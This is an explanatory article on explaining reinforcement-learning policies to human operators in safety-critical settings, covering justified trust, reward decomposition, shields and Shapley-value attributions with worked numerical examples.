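# Explaining reinforcement-learning policies in safety-critical decisions with theory of mind, causal models and Shapley values

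## What a reinforcement-learning policy is and what justified trust in it means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training shifts its behaviour towards actions that bring more reward over time. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities of actions. The policy is usually a neural network. Researchers have trained policies to play games, steer robots and control fusion reactors, and have proposed them for drug dosing, driving and power grids.

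In safety-critical work, a person usually supervises the policy or decides whether to follow its recommendations. This operator sees the recommended action but not the reasons for it, because a neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numerical weights. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to supply these reasons. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in the field. One group of methods uses Shapley values, a tool from game theory, to divide the credit for a decision among the agent's inputs. Another group traces the effects of an action through a causal model. Research on explanation also uses theory of mind, the capacity to represent what someone else believes, to fit an explanation to what the operator already thinks.

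In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) ask whether an operator should entrust a fusion reactor to an agent whose decisions the operator cannot understand. In daily use, the operator faces that choice with each decision the agent makes. A useful explanation helps the operator follow the policy where it is right and step in where it is wrong. This is harder than making the operator comfortable with the policy.

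### States, actions and returns

Suppose a policy controls the speed of a car approaching a parked van on a wet street, with made-up numbers throughout. The agent observes three state features: a speed of 50 km/h, a distance of 30 m to the van, and a wet road. It can brake or hold its speed. Each second at a steady speed earns a reward of 1, each second of braking earns 0, and a collision earns −100. In one case out of twenty, a pedestrian steps out from behind the van. The car passes safely if it has braked, but if it has held its speed, it hits the pedestrian in the next second and the episode ends. Without a collision, the episode lasts three seconds. After the first choice, the policy holds the car's speed steady.

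Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the present state and action settle those probabilities, whatever happened earlier. (Strictly, the car's sensors miss the pedestrian behind the van, which makes the problem "partially observable"; the example treats the pedestrian as chance.)

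The return is the discounted sum of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. With γ = 0.9, the two actions compare as follows.

| Action now | Expected reward, second 1 | Second 2 | Second 3 | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.71 |
| Hold speed | 1 | −4.05 | 0.95 | −1.88 |

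The value −4.05 is the average of a reward of 1 in 95% of cases and a loss of 100 in 5%. Braking has the higher Q-value, so a policy that always takes the action with the highest Q-value brakes. The value function V(s) gives the expected return from state s, averaged over the actions the policy might take there. For a policy that brakes nine times out of ten, V(s) is 0.9 × 1.71 + 0.1 × (−1.88), or about 1.35.

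Nobody hands the agent these numbers. In Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, the agent starts from rough estimates and corrects them after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Other algorithms train a policy network and a value function at the same time. In both cases, the estimates depend on what happened in training. If no pedestrian ever stepped out in the simulator, holding speed would have a Q-value of 2.71, and the policy would drive past the van at 50 km/h even though it had no collisions in training.

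### Why a policy is harder to explain than a classifier

Like a reinforcement-learning policy, a classifier that labels X-ray images turns many input features into one output through an opaque network. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some explanation methods therefore carry over directly, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. But these methods explain a decision by its current inputs, and the reasons for an agent's action may lie in the past or future. In their example, an agent turns right because it picked up a blue key some steps earlier and the blue lock is in that direction, so its current position alone would not explain the turn.

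The reason for braking, by contrast, lies in what happens later. Braking earns less than holding speed in the first second, and only the second after that justifies it. A map that highlighted the distance to the van would be accurate but would leave out the pedestrian. The Q-value alone doesn't help much either, because it combines all future rewards into one number. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) treats this loss of information about timing as a core obstacle and addresses it by estimating the expected outcome separately for each future step. The middle columns of the table above give this kind of explanation.

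A policy also affects which states it reaches. A car that brakes early will seldom be beside a van at 50 km/h, so its driving logs will contain few examples of what it would do there. By contrast, the label on one X-ray has no effect on which X-ray comes next. Gajcin and Dusparic add that reinforcement learning has no natural equivalent of a fixed training set, so explanation methods that use one need reworking.

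Judging actions by their outcomes can also mislead for a long time. In 95 of 100 cases, a car that holds its speed passes the van with a return of 2.71, a full point more than braking would have brought. Holding speed is the worse action, but it looks better until a collision happens. Good average results can hide individual failures too. *STACHE* (2025), a paper on explaining individual actions, gives the example of a taxi agent that generally performs well but suddenly turns into a wall.

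### Explaining afterwards or building a readable policy

Engineers can avoid the opaque network by restricting the policy from the start to a form that people can read, such as an equation, a list of rules or a decision tree, which reaches an action through a series of tests on the features. One branch of the tree might make the car brake if the distance is under 40 m and the road is wet. The policy is then its own explanation, so the two cannot disagree. Alternatively, engineers can train whatever network performs best and apply a separate explanation method later. Researchers call the first approach "intrinsic" explainability and the second "post-hoc". Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that train a readable substitute, or surrogate, to imitate an opaque policy.

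The drawback of a surrogate tree depends on whether it replaces the network or only explains it. A tree that replaces the network gives the operator an exact explanation of the controller, but may be a weaker controller. If the network stays in charge, the tree's explanation is false wherever the two would act differently.

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, compared the performance of trained networks with that of decision trees fitted to the networks' recorded actions. Each tree had at most 1,024 leaves (the end points at which a tree specifies an action). The tree scored 488 against the network's 500 on the simple task of balancing a pole, 5,023 against 8,898 on a simulated running robot, and 1,815 against 3,917 on a two-legged walker. On one version of a lunar-landing task, however, the tree beat its network by 233 to 149. Because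 the trees were limited in size and fitted to finished networks, these results do not show how well a tree would perform if engineers trained it directly.

A thousand leaves are also too many to read, so Ringer and Tokic cut the trees back. On another version of the landing task, a tree with 32 leaves kept about 78% of the network's reward, compared with 90% for the full tree. They measured readability only by the number of leaves, so it is unknown whether people understand the smaller tree better, and they call for user studies. From a readable rule such as "Under 40 m and wet: brake", an operator can learn exactly what the policy does, but not that a pedestrian is the reason braking is sensible.

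### Justified trust

*X-ToM* (Akula, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measures how well a person can tell when to trust a machine. Justified positive trust is the share of the machine's right decisions that the person expected to be right, and justified negative trust is the share of its wrong decisions that the person expected to be wrong. The paper measures both for image recognition, with a system that models its user's beliefs, but it presents the definition as general and mentions clinical decisions as a possible use.

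Suppose a policy is right in 80 of 100 decisions. The operator expects it to be right in 72 of those 80 and wrong in 5 of the other 20. Positive trust is then justified in 90% of the cases where the policy is right, and negative trust in 25% of the cases where it is wrong. The table compares this baseline with two hypothetical explanations, one that only raises the operator's confidence and one that helps the operator spot errors.

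| | No explanation | Explanation that only reassures | Explanation that exposes errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified positive trust | 72 of 80 (90%) | 78 of 80 (97.5%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Justified negative trust | 5 of 20 (25%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Correct expectations in all | 77 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 86 of 100 |
| Wrong decisions the operator expects to be right | 15 | 18 | 6 |

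The reassuring explanation improves the first figure and worsens the second. It also raises the operator's overall accuracy from 77 to 80, because most of the policy's decisions are right and trusting it more is usually correct. An operator who never doubted the policy would also score 80. But if the operator acts on these expectations, and following a wrong decision does ten times the harm of overriding a right one, total harm rises from 158 units to 182. A single score for "trust" or "accuracy" therefore cannot show whether an explanation has made supervision safer. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) gives a psychological reason to keep the figures separate, which is that people always hold a mixture of justified and unjustified trust and mistrust towards a computer system, often at the same moment and about different tasks.

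The definition is harder to apply to policies than to images, for two reasons. First, an image has a correct label, but it is less obvious what makes an action right. Judged by its outcome, holding speed past the van is right 95 times in 100. Expected return is a better standard, but estimating it from the policy's own Q-values would be circular, because those values may be wrong. The judgement has to come from outside the policy, either from experts or from a trusted simulator. Second, good policies make few errors. At an error rate of 1%, an evaluator needs about 2,000 decisions to collect 20 wrong ones, and each of those 20 still changes justified negative trust by five percentage points.

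### Trust, understanding and reliance

The word "trust" is also used for both an attitude and a behaviour, and a person can show one without the other. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as the attitude and reliance as the behaviour, which an observer can record by noting whether the person accepts or rejects the advice. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. If the operator in the worked case acts on every expectation, the starting point contains 15 instances of over-reliance and 8 of under-reliance.

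However, people do not always act on their expectations. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a driver who has little faith in a navigation device but follows it because she does not know the way. An operator with no time to work out a dose may likewise follow a policy without much faith in it. Mehrotra and colleagues reserve "justified trust" for this kind of behaviour, while Akula and colleagues apply it to what the person expects. Akula and colleagues' sense is more useful for judging an explanation because it separates what the operator has learned about the policy from the pressures on the operator to act.

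Researchers have not settled on which of these to measure. Among the 65 papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, nearly 40% looked at trust as a belief, mostly through people's own ratings, and about 26% looked at behaviour. Ratings are easy to collect, but in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) object that ratings reveal users' opinions and not whether an explanation works in practice.

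Understanding a policy differs from having justified trust in it. An operator's mental model is their picture of how the policy behaves, and one common test of it is to ask them what the policy will do next. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a person may feel satisfied with an explanation while holding a patchy or mistaken picture. They also cite an older finding that people can run a simulated industrial process well with a limited and even incorrect understanding of it. An operator who predicts correctly may still lack justified trust. For example, they may foresee that the car will hold its speed past the van and see nothing wrong with that. Negative trust is justified only when the operator also recognises the action as a mistake.

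## Choosing the question an explanation must answer

An operator who has to recognise a policy's mistakes can ask about one decision or about the policy as a whole. For the car approaching the parked van, the questions might be:

- Why does the car brake here?
- Why does it brake and not hold its speed?
- Would it still brake if the road were dry?
- How does it generally drive near parked vehicles?
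- In which situations does it fail?

A local explanation answers a question about one decision, and a global explanation answers a question about the whole policy. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) connects global explanations with trust in a model and local ones with trust in a single prediction. Operators need both, at different times. An operator with one second to decide whether to take the wheel of a self-driving car cannot study how it drives in general, but one who has learned beforehand where it fails will know when to watch closely. An operator considering overriding the policy usually has another action in mind, so explaining why the policy did not choose that action tends to be more useful at that moment than only explaining why it chose its own.

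Published methods cover these questions unevenly. Saulières counts 54 works that explain an action by the features of the current state and 31 that explain it by its expected consequences. Only five works construct a similar state in which the agent would have acted differently, which is the kind of explanation needed to answer the question about the dry road.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

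Even a plain "why?" is ambiguous, because it can be about behaviour, outcomes or predictions, which Beechey and colleagues distinguish. Behaviour is the agent's choice of action. An outcome is a measurable consequence of that behaviour, such as the expected return. A prediction is an estimate of an outcome by the agent or an outside observer.

In one example, a car finds its way by road signs that each show an arrow and a distance. At the first junction the arrow points right and the car turns right, although the left route also leads to the destination and is just as long. The sign therefore explains the car's behaviour (turning right) but has no influence on the outcome (the distance travelled).

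Beechey and colleagues quantify this with Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among the features. Each turn subtracts 1 from the return and arrival adds 10, so the return from the first junction is 8 whichever way the car goes. Suppose the car follows the arrow when the arrow is visible and otherwise picks a direction at random.

| Credit at the first junction | Behaviour (probability of turning right) | Outcome (expected return) | Prediction (estimated return) |
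|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | +0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Distance | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

The arrow raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1, so it gets all the credit for the behaviour. The distance also affects the predicted return, even though the car ignores it. An observer who knows only that the car is at one of the two junctions on its route would estimate a return of 8.5, halfway between 8 at the first and 9 at the second. Either the arrow or the distance is enough to show that this is the first junction, which lowers the estimate to 8, so the two share the drop equally.

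At the second junction the arrow does affect the outcome. It points left, and a right turn leads off the map. Following the arrow brings a return of 9, while guessing brings 4 on average, so the arrow's credit for the outcome is 5.

An explanation of an agent's prediction can miss what an operator needs to know about the outcome. Beechey and colleagues consider a tic-tac-toe agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw and the estimated return is always zero. In one position, the agent will lose unless it blocks the opponent from completing a line. An explanation of the prediction gives every square zero credit because no square changes the estimate, while an explanation of the outcome gives the most credit to the opponent's two threatening squares. The operator of a safety-critical system would want the explanation of the outcome, but Beechey and colleagues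 show that earlier applications of Shapley values to reinforcement learning did not provide one.

An explanation of a prediction also repeats any error in that prediction. For example, a car trained without pedestrians wrongly predicts a return of 2.71 from holding its speed.

### Saliency maps

For an agent that sees through a camera, one way to make a saliency map is to blur a small patch of the image, measure how much the policy's output changes, and repeat this across the image. Other methods use the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, or attention modules, which weight parts of the image inside the network. Saulières lists 32 works on such maps. One well-known blurring method produces a map for the policy, which explains behaviour, and another for the value function, which explains a prediction, so an operator has to know which map is on the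 screen.

Saulières reproduces a map from the video game Ms Pac-Man, made as the agent moves right. The map gives weight to the player's figure and the pills along the right-hand path, and none to the icon for a spare life. A viewer can tell that the agent was not reacting to the icon, but can only guess that it moved right to eat the pills. Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) object in *xSRL* that such tools deal with single, static decisions, while a safety-critical agent has to balance immediate reward against long-term risk.

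### Reward decomposition

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, start from a racing car that swerves. Its Q-values would not reveal whether it swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle. Their remedy is to split the reward into named types before training and to learn a separate Q-value for each type c. The parts add up to the whole:

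Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

In the example of the parked van, the reward has two natural types, progress and collisions. Splitting the Q-values for braking and holding speed gives:

| Reward type | Brake | Hold speed | Advantage of braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 1.71 | 2.62 | −0.91 |
| Collision | 0 | −4.50 | +4.50 |
| Total Q-value | 1.71 | −1.88 | +3.59 |

Braking gives up 0.91 in progress but avoids an expected collision loss of 4.50, which answers the question "why not hold your speed?" Juozapaitis and colleagues call the last column a reward difference explanation. It gets long when there are many reward types (the video game Dota 2 has more than ten), so they also define a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation. To find it, a program adds up the chosen action's advantages, starting with the largest, until their sum exceeds the total of the disadvantages. Here the collision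 advantage alone is enough, because 4.50 is greater than 0.91.

The parts are only meaningful if the training method keeps them consistent. One earlier method trains each part as if it alone controlled the agent. For the car, the progress part would be calculated as if the car always took the fastest action from then on, and the collision part as if it always took the safest. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried this method on a small grid with gold, treasure and cliffs. The agent stopped in the square below the treasure and kept pushing against a wall. Its separate Q-values showed that the gold part included gold to be collected later, although the agent never went to get it. Their own method first finds the next action with the highest total and then updates every part for that action. They prove that the parts then converge to the correct values when the agent stores its Q-values in a table,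 but for neural networks they have only experiments.

Decomposition can reveal mistakes that an operator could not see from a total, such as the 2.71 for holding speed. For example, if the car had never encountered a pedestrian in training, both collision values would be zero, and an operator who knows the street could see that this is wrong. However, the operator has to know roughly what the collision value should be, and the table does not show which state features led to it.

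Engineers also have to split the reward before training, so they can't use the method on a finished policy whose reward was a single number. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extend the approach to many algorithms that train a policy and a value function together, and use it to diagnose agents during design. Shefin and colleagues point out that designers often handle safety through a separate objective or policy, so no part of the reward represents it. We also can't tell from the arithmetic alone whether people read such numbers correctly. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested this for saliency maps and reward bars with 124 people.

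### Summaries, stand-in trees and maps of risk

To learn how a policy behaves in general, an operator can watch short clips chosen by the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm instead of hours of mostly uneventful recordings. The algorithm selects clips around important states, measuring importance by the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions. The gap at the parked van is 3.59, so the algorithm would probably include that moment. If the car had trained without pedestrians, the gap would be only 1.00, and the algorithm might leave the moment out. A summary based on the policy's own Q-values can therefore miss the situations in which those values are most wrong.

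*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) combined HIGHLIGHTS clips with reward decomposition in two user studies. Decomposition was generally the more useful of the two for working out an agent's priorities, but the clips improved understanding further when agents' preferences differed only slightly.

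A decision tree trained to imitate the policy also gives a general picture of it, and an operator can follow another branch to see what the tree would do on a dry road. Saulières finds that trees are the most common surrogate, with 17 works. Some trees are small because they use tests that are harder to read. One has 1.1% as many parameters as the network it imitates, but each of its tests compares a weighted sum of several features with zero.

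Shefin and colleagues built xSRL to show where a policy fails. They train two extra Q-functions for a finished policy, one for the task reward and one for the risk of breaking a safety rule. They group similar states into the nodes of a graph, connect the nodes by the agent's actions, and attach both estimates to each node. An operator can follow the graph towards the goal and see where the risk rises. The graph describes the policy only roughly, and it predicted the agent's action correctly 63.4% of the time when nothing disturbed the agent.

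They also asked 270 participants what an agent would do in a high-risk state, why it had acted as it did, and whether it would reach its goal safely. Some agents had a safety mechanism, and others were under attack without one. Participants answered 48% of questions about the unprotected agents correctly with the two risk estimates alone, 60% with the graph alone and 60% with both. For the protected agents, the figures were 69%, 74% and 77%. Adding the risk estimates to the graph therefore helped a little with the protected agents but, on average, not with the unprotected ones, which an operator most needs to recognise.

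### Shields and their explanation

An operator who is given an explanation must still stop a bad action themselves. A shield is a separate program that blocks such actions automatically. At each step, it gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. Engineers compute the shield from a model of the environment and a safety rule, such as "never collide". For every state and action, they calculate the probability of breaking the rule within a set number of steps if the agent takes that action and then always takes the safest one available. If this probability exceeds a chosen threshold, the action counts as unsafe.

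Holding speed past the van carries a 5% risk and braking carries none. The shield would block holding speed if its risk threshold were 1%, but would permit both actions if it were 10%. An explanation of the shield can show that an action's risk exceeds the threshold, but people have to justify the threshold.

A shield is usually a large lookup table, which is about as hard to understand as the policy. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the table with a hierarchy of small trees. The top tree sorts states into four categories:

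- **Safe:** every action is within the risk threshold.
- **Critical:** some actions are within it and others are not.
- **Dangerous:** every action exceeds it, so the shield permits only the least risky one.
- **Unsafe:** the agent has already broken the rule.

In one example, a vehicle is at position 3 with an obstacle at position 7, and the operator asks why it may not keep its speed. The top tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 m. A second tree, which covers only critical states, shows that braking is the only permitted action when the distance is under 5 m. A third tree shows that if the vehicle keeps its speed, it will reach position 5, from where it will hit the obstacle within two steps even if it brakes.

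When chance is involved, the third tree collects the most probable paths to an accident until their combined probability exceeds the permitted risk. In a test on a slippery grid with holes, the permitted risk was 7.5%. For one forbidden move, the tree contained paths into a hole with a combined probability of 8%.

Rieder and colleagues compared the size of these trees with the lookup table and with a single tree for the whole shield. For a three-lane motorway on which the car could change speed, the table had 232,216 entries and the single tree had 555 nodes. The top tree of the hierarchy had 57 nodes, and the trees below it had 45 on average. In the simplest motorway task, the top tree was no smaller than the single tree, as both had seven nodes. On the slippery grid, a laptop took about two seconds to build a tree. Engineers prepare the top tree in advance, and the software builds the others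 when the operator asks for them.

The top tree classifies every state exactly as the shield's risk calculation does, so it avoids the mismatch between a surrogate and the policy it imitates. But it explains only the shield. If the shield permits three actions, the trees don't explain why the policy chooses one over the others. The trees also depend on the model of the environment. If the model had no pedestrians, holding speed past the van would have zero risk, so the shield would permit it and the trees would show it as safe. Rieder and colleagues judged readability by the number of nodes and left a user study to future work.

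### From question to method

The table below also covers action influence models, which trace an action's effects through a causal graph, and explanations fitted to what the operator believes. Whether a method can run during a live decision depends partly on the job, since a doctor choosing a dose may have minutes and a driver may have about a second.

| Operator's question | Method | What it needs | During a live decision? |
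|---|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the image affected this action? | Saliency map | Access to the policy; for some methods, to the inside of its network | Yes, though blurring many patches is slower |
| Which features affected this action, its outcome or its predicted return? | Shapley values | Named features, access to the policy and a record of the states it visits; for outcomes, usually a simulator | With few features, or by approximation |
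| Why this action and not that one, in terms of goals? | Reward decomposition | A reward split into named types before training | Yes |
| Why this action and not that one, in terms of effects? | Action influence model | Named features, a causal graph and data from the agent's experience | Yes, once engineers have fitted the model |
| What if the situation were different? | Counterfactual state | Access to the policy, and a simulator or a program that generates realistic states | Depends on how long the search takes |
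| How does the policy behave in general? | Summary of selected moments | The policy's Q-values, and recordings or a simulator | No, the operator studies it beforehand |
| What rule does the policy roughly follow? | Stand-in decision tree | Named features and recorded decisions | Yes, if the tree is ready and small |
| Where does the policy fail? | Graph with risk estimates | Recorded episodes that include safety violations, and named features to label the graph | The risk estimate yes; the graph is for study beforehand |
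| Why did the shield block this action? | Hierarchy of trees | Named features, a model of the environment and a safety rule | Top tree at once; the others may take seconds |
| What does this operator still misunderstand? | Explanation fitted to the operator's beliefs | A model of the operator, plus one of the methods above | Only if there is time to learn what the operator believes |

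## Using Shapley values to divide a Q-value among state features

Reward decomposition shows an operator which goals favour an action, but not which state features do. Shapley values can show this. Lloyd Shapley devised them in the early 1950s to divide the result of a joint effort fairly among the participants. In an explanation of a policy, the features are the participants, and the result can be a Q-value, the probability of an action or the return. The calculation is the same for all three, but the Shapley values mean something different in each case, and an operator who confuses them can misunderstand the policy.

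### The formula and its axioms

Beechey and colleagues illustrate Shapley values with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a vote passes with a simple majority. No party can pass a vote alone, but any two can. If the parties join a vote one at a time, the second to join turns failure into success, so it contributes 1 and the others contribute 0. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and C has as much voting power as A or B despite having only 2 seats.

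The general calculation needs a characteristic function v(C), which gives the result that any subset, or coalition, C of the players would produce. If F is the set of all n players, the Shapley value of player i is:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

The sum runs over every coalition C that leaves out i, and |C| is the number of players in C. The first bracket is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of C come before i, which is always ½ when there are only two players. The second bracket is the amount that i adds by joining C.

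Shapley proved that no other division satisfies all four of these axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the players' shares add up to v(F) − v(∅), the result with everyone minus the result with no one.
- **Linearity:** if a result is a weighted sum of two other results, each player's share of it is the same weighted sum of that player's shares of the two.
- **Symmetry:** two players who would add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
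- **Nullity:** a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.

Nullity does not follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues describe it as a consequence of them. Splitting the total equally among all players satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry, yet it gives a share to players who contribute nothing. An explanation that divided credit this way would credit a sensor with no bearing on the decision.

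The axioms determine how to divide a result once we have a characteristic function v, but not which function to use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, this is often the most consequential modelling choice. Anyone can work out v for a parliament by counting seats, but for a policy, someone has to decide what it would do, or predict, without some of its inputs.

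### A Q-value with some features missing

A trained network needs a number for every input, so it cannot give a Q-value for half a state. Engineers could fill the gaps with a placeholder such as zero. However, this can create states unlike any the policy has met and make the attributions unreliable, a problem that *ReShap* (2026), a paper on copying policies into a readable form, also notes. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, use an average instead:

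v(C) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) Q(s′, a)

Here s_C stands for the values of the known features, and the sum runs over all states s′. The weight p(s′ | s_C) is the probability that an agent following its policy is in state s′, given those values. For example, if we know only that the road is wet, v is the average Q-value of braking over the wet-road states the car visits, weighted by how often it visits each one. If we know none of the features, v is the same weighted average over all the states it visits.

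By the efficiency axiom, the Shapley values then add up to the difference between the action's Q-value in this state and its average Q-value. They therefore explain why this Q-value is above or below average, but they don't account for the whole Q-value.

An operator can combine this method with reward decomposition because Shapley values are linear, so a feature's share of the total Q-value is the sum of its shares of the parts. An explanation could then show how much the wet road contributes to the collision part and how much to the progress part.

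The same axiom applies to the question "why brake rather than hold your speed?", because the advantage of braking is one Q-value minus another. This advantage is 3.59 at the parked van and −1 on an open road. If the car spent nine-tenths of its time on open roads and the rest beside such vans, the average advantage would be −0.54. The Shapley values of the features at the van would then add up to 4.13, the difference between 3.59 and that average.

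### Gridworld-A: credit without influence

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek use an example called Gridworld-A to show how such numbers can mislead. The grid is two squares wide and three high, and the agent observes its column, x, and its row, y. It starts in one of the two bottom squares, states 1 and 2, with equal probability. States 3 and 4 are the squares above them, and the two top squares are goals. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching a goal adds 10, and rewards are not discounted.

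The best action is North in every state. The agent needs two moves from the bottom row (states 1 and 2), so the Q-value of North is 8 there. It needs one move from the middle row (states 3 and 4), so the Q-value is 9 there. An agent that always goes North spends equal time in all four states.

The table gives the characteristic values for state 1, where x and y are both 1. The last column shows the return the agent would actually get from state 1 if it could see only those features.

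| Known features | Possible states | Average Q-value of North | Actual return from state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8.5 | 8 |
| x only | 1, 3 | 8.5 | 8 |
| y only | 1, 2 | 8 | 8 |
| x and y | 1 | 8 | 8 |

The feature y can join first or second, and each order has a weight of ½. The same applies to x:

φ_y = ½ [(8 − 8.5) + (8 − 8.5)] = −0.5

φ_x = ½ [(8.5 − 8.5) + (8 − 8)] = 0

The two values add up to −0.5, which is 8 minus the average, 8.5. In states 3 and 4, the same calculation gives y a value of +0.5. The row therefore lowers the predicted return when the agent is far from the goal and raises it when the agent is close.

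The agent doesn't need to know its row to do well. If we hid the row, the agent would still go North and get a return of 8 from state 1. Applying the Shapley formula to the last column gives zero for both features. The −0.5 correctly explains the prediction but does not explain the agent's performance, although an operator might conclude from it that the agent needs the row.

The mismatch arises because the averaged Q-values all belong to the original policy, which takes every feature as input. Hiding y in this calculation limits what an observer knows about the agent's position, but the policy still receives y, so the calculation cannot show how the agent would act without it.

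### Three characteristic functions

Beechey and colleagues therefore define a separate characteristic function for behaviour, for outcomes and for predictions. They call the framework SVERL, for "Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning". For behaviour, the function gives the probability of action a in state s when the agent knows only the features in C:

π_C(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) π(s′, a)

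When only some features are known, the restricted policy takes an action with the average probability that the original policy takes it in states matching those features. Among all policies limited to those features, this one is provably the closest to the original by mean squared error. The method does not train a new agent on fewer features, because that agent would solve a different problem. If the original policy were poor, the new agent might not share the faults that an operator needs to know about.

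In one example, an agent moves clockwise around four squares and sees each square's number and colour. In square 3, which is green, it goes North. The number alone identifies the square, but green could also mean square 4, where the agent goes West. Overall, the agent takes each direction a quarter of the time. The number gets a Shapley value of 0.625 for North, and the colour gets 0.125. The colour also gets 0.125 for West, the wrong action in square 3, because seeing green makes West more likely too.

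For outcomes, the characteristic function is the expected return from s when the agent acts on partial information in that state only:

v_C(s) = expected return from s, using π_C in s and the original policy π everywhere else

Any change in return must then come from what the agent could not see in s. The function for predictions is the same kind of average as the one for Q-values, but it uses the estimated return from each state, V(s′), instead of Q(s′, a).

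The averages in these functions measure how informative a feature is, even if the network ignores it. In the junction example, they would split the credit for the right turn equally between the arrow and the distance, even if the car steered by the arrow alone, because either one identifies the junction on that route.

A small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind shows how much the three explanations can differ. The hidden code is AB, and the agent first guesses AA. The clue shows that one letter is in the right place, which leaves AB and BA as possible codes. The agent then guesses BA. The clue gets large positive credit for this choice and for its outcome, because it rules out the other codes. It gets large negative credit for the predicted return, because a clue of zero would have left only one possible code and so a higher predicted return.

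### What explanations of outcomes add

In a second grid, Gridworld-B, the best action is East in state 1 and North everywhere else. Beechey and colleagues later published the calculation for a five-state grid with the same best actions. A move into a wall costs a point and leaves the agent where it is. These are the values for state 1:

| Known features | Probability of going East | Expected return |
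|---|---|---|
| None | 1/7 | 0 |
| y only | 1/3 | 4 |
| x only | 1 | 6 |
| x and y | 1 | 6 |

An agent following this policy is seldom in state 1. Without any information it therefore mostly tries to go North, and it wastes several moves before it goes East. The column identifies state 1 among the squares it visits, while the row only narrows them down to two. The Shapley values are:

φ_x = ½ [(6 − 0) + (6 − 4)] = 4

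φ_y = ½ [(4 − 0) + (6 − 6)] = 2

In state 2, the best action is North. The expected return is 6.83 with no information, 7 with only the column (x), 6.5 with only the row (y) and 7 with both. This gives x a Shapley value of about +0.33 and y a value of about −0.17. The value of y is negative because an agent that knows only its row might be in state 1, so it goes East more often than it would with no information.

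The 2023 paper also measures how much each feature contributes to performance overall. It hides features in every state, not just one, and averages the results over the states the agent visits. In Gridworld-B, the column contributes 1.43 and the row 0.64. By efficiency, their sum, 2.07, is the average return an agent would lose if it could see neither coordinate in any state. For self-driving cars, the paper suggests using such totals to find which parts of a car's observations matter most for its driving, so that road authorities can improve those parts of the road system.

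Averaging doesn't work this way for behaviour or predictions. Beechey and colleagues prove that, in both cases, each feature's credit averages exactly zero over the states the agent visits. In Gridworld-A, for instance, the −0.5 in the bottom row and the +0.5 in the middle row cancel out.

A feature can also matter more for behaviour than for the return. In one state of a third grid, the column raises the probability of the best action more than the row does, but the two contribute equally to the return because the column also raises the probability of the worst action.

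The taxi example is closer to a practical task. A taxi moves around a five-by-five grid with four marked locations, picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. The agent observes the taxi's column and row, the passenger's location and the destination. Each action subtracts 1 from the reward, a successful delivery adds 20, and trying to pick up or drop off in the wrong place subtracts a further 10.

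In one state, the passenger is waiting at location B and wants to go to location G. The passenger's location contributes a large amount to the return, as expected. But the destination contributes negatively, because a taxi that observes the destination and not the passenger's location becomes more likely to drive to the destination first, with nobody on board. In another state, the passenger is in the taxi and wants to go to B, and the passenger's location and the destination are both important for the return.

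### Running SHAP on a policy or value function

Engineers applied Shapley values to policies before this framework existed. They mostly used SHAP, a popular Python package that estimates Shapley values for any machine-learning model. Some applied it to policies for traffic lights, drones and ship docking, and others to the value function of a controller for power-grid emergencies. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek object that this work never established what the values mean for an agent that acts over time. SHAP also treats features as independent, which is a problem when they are correlated.

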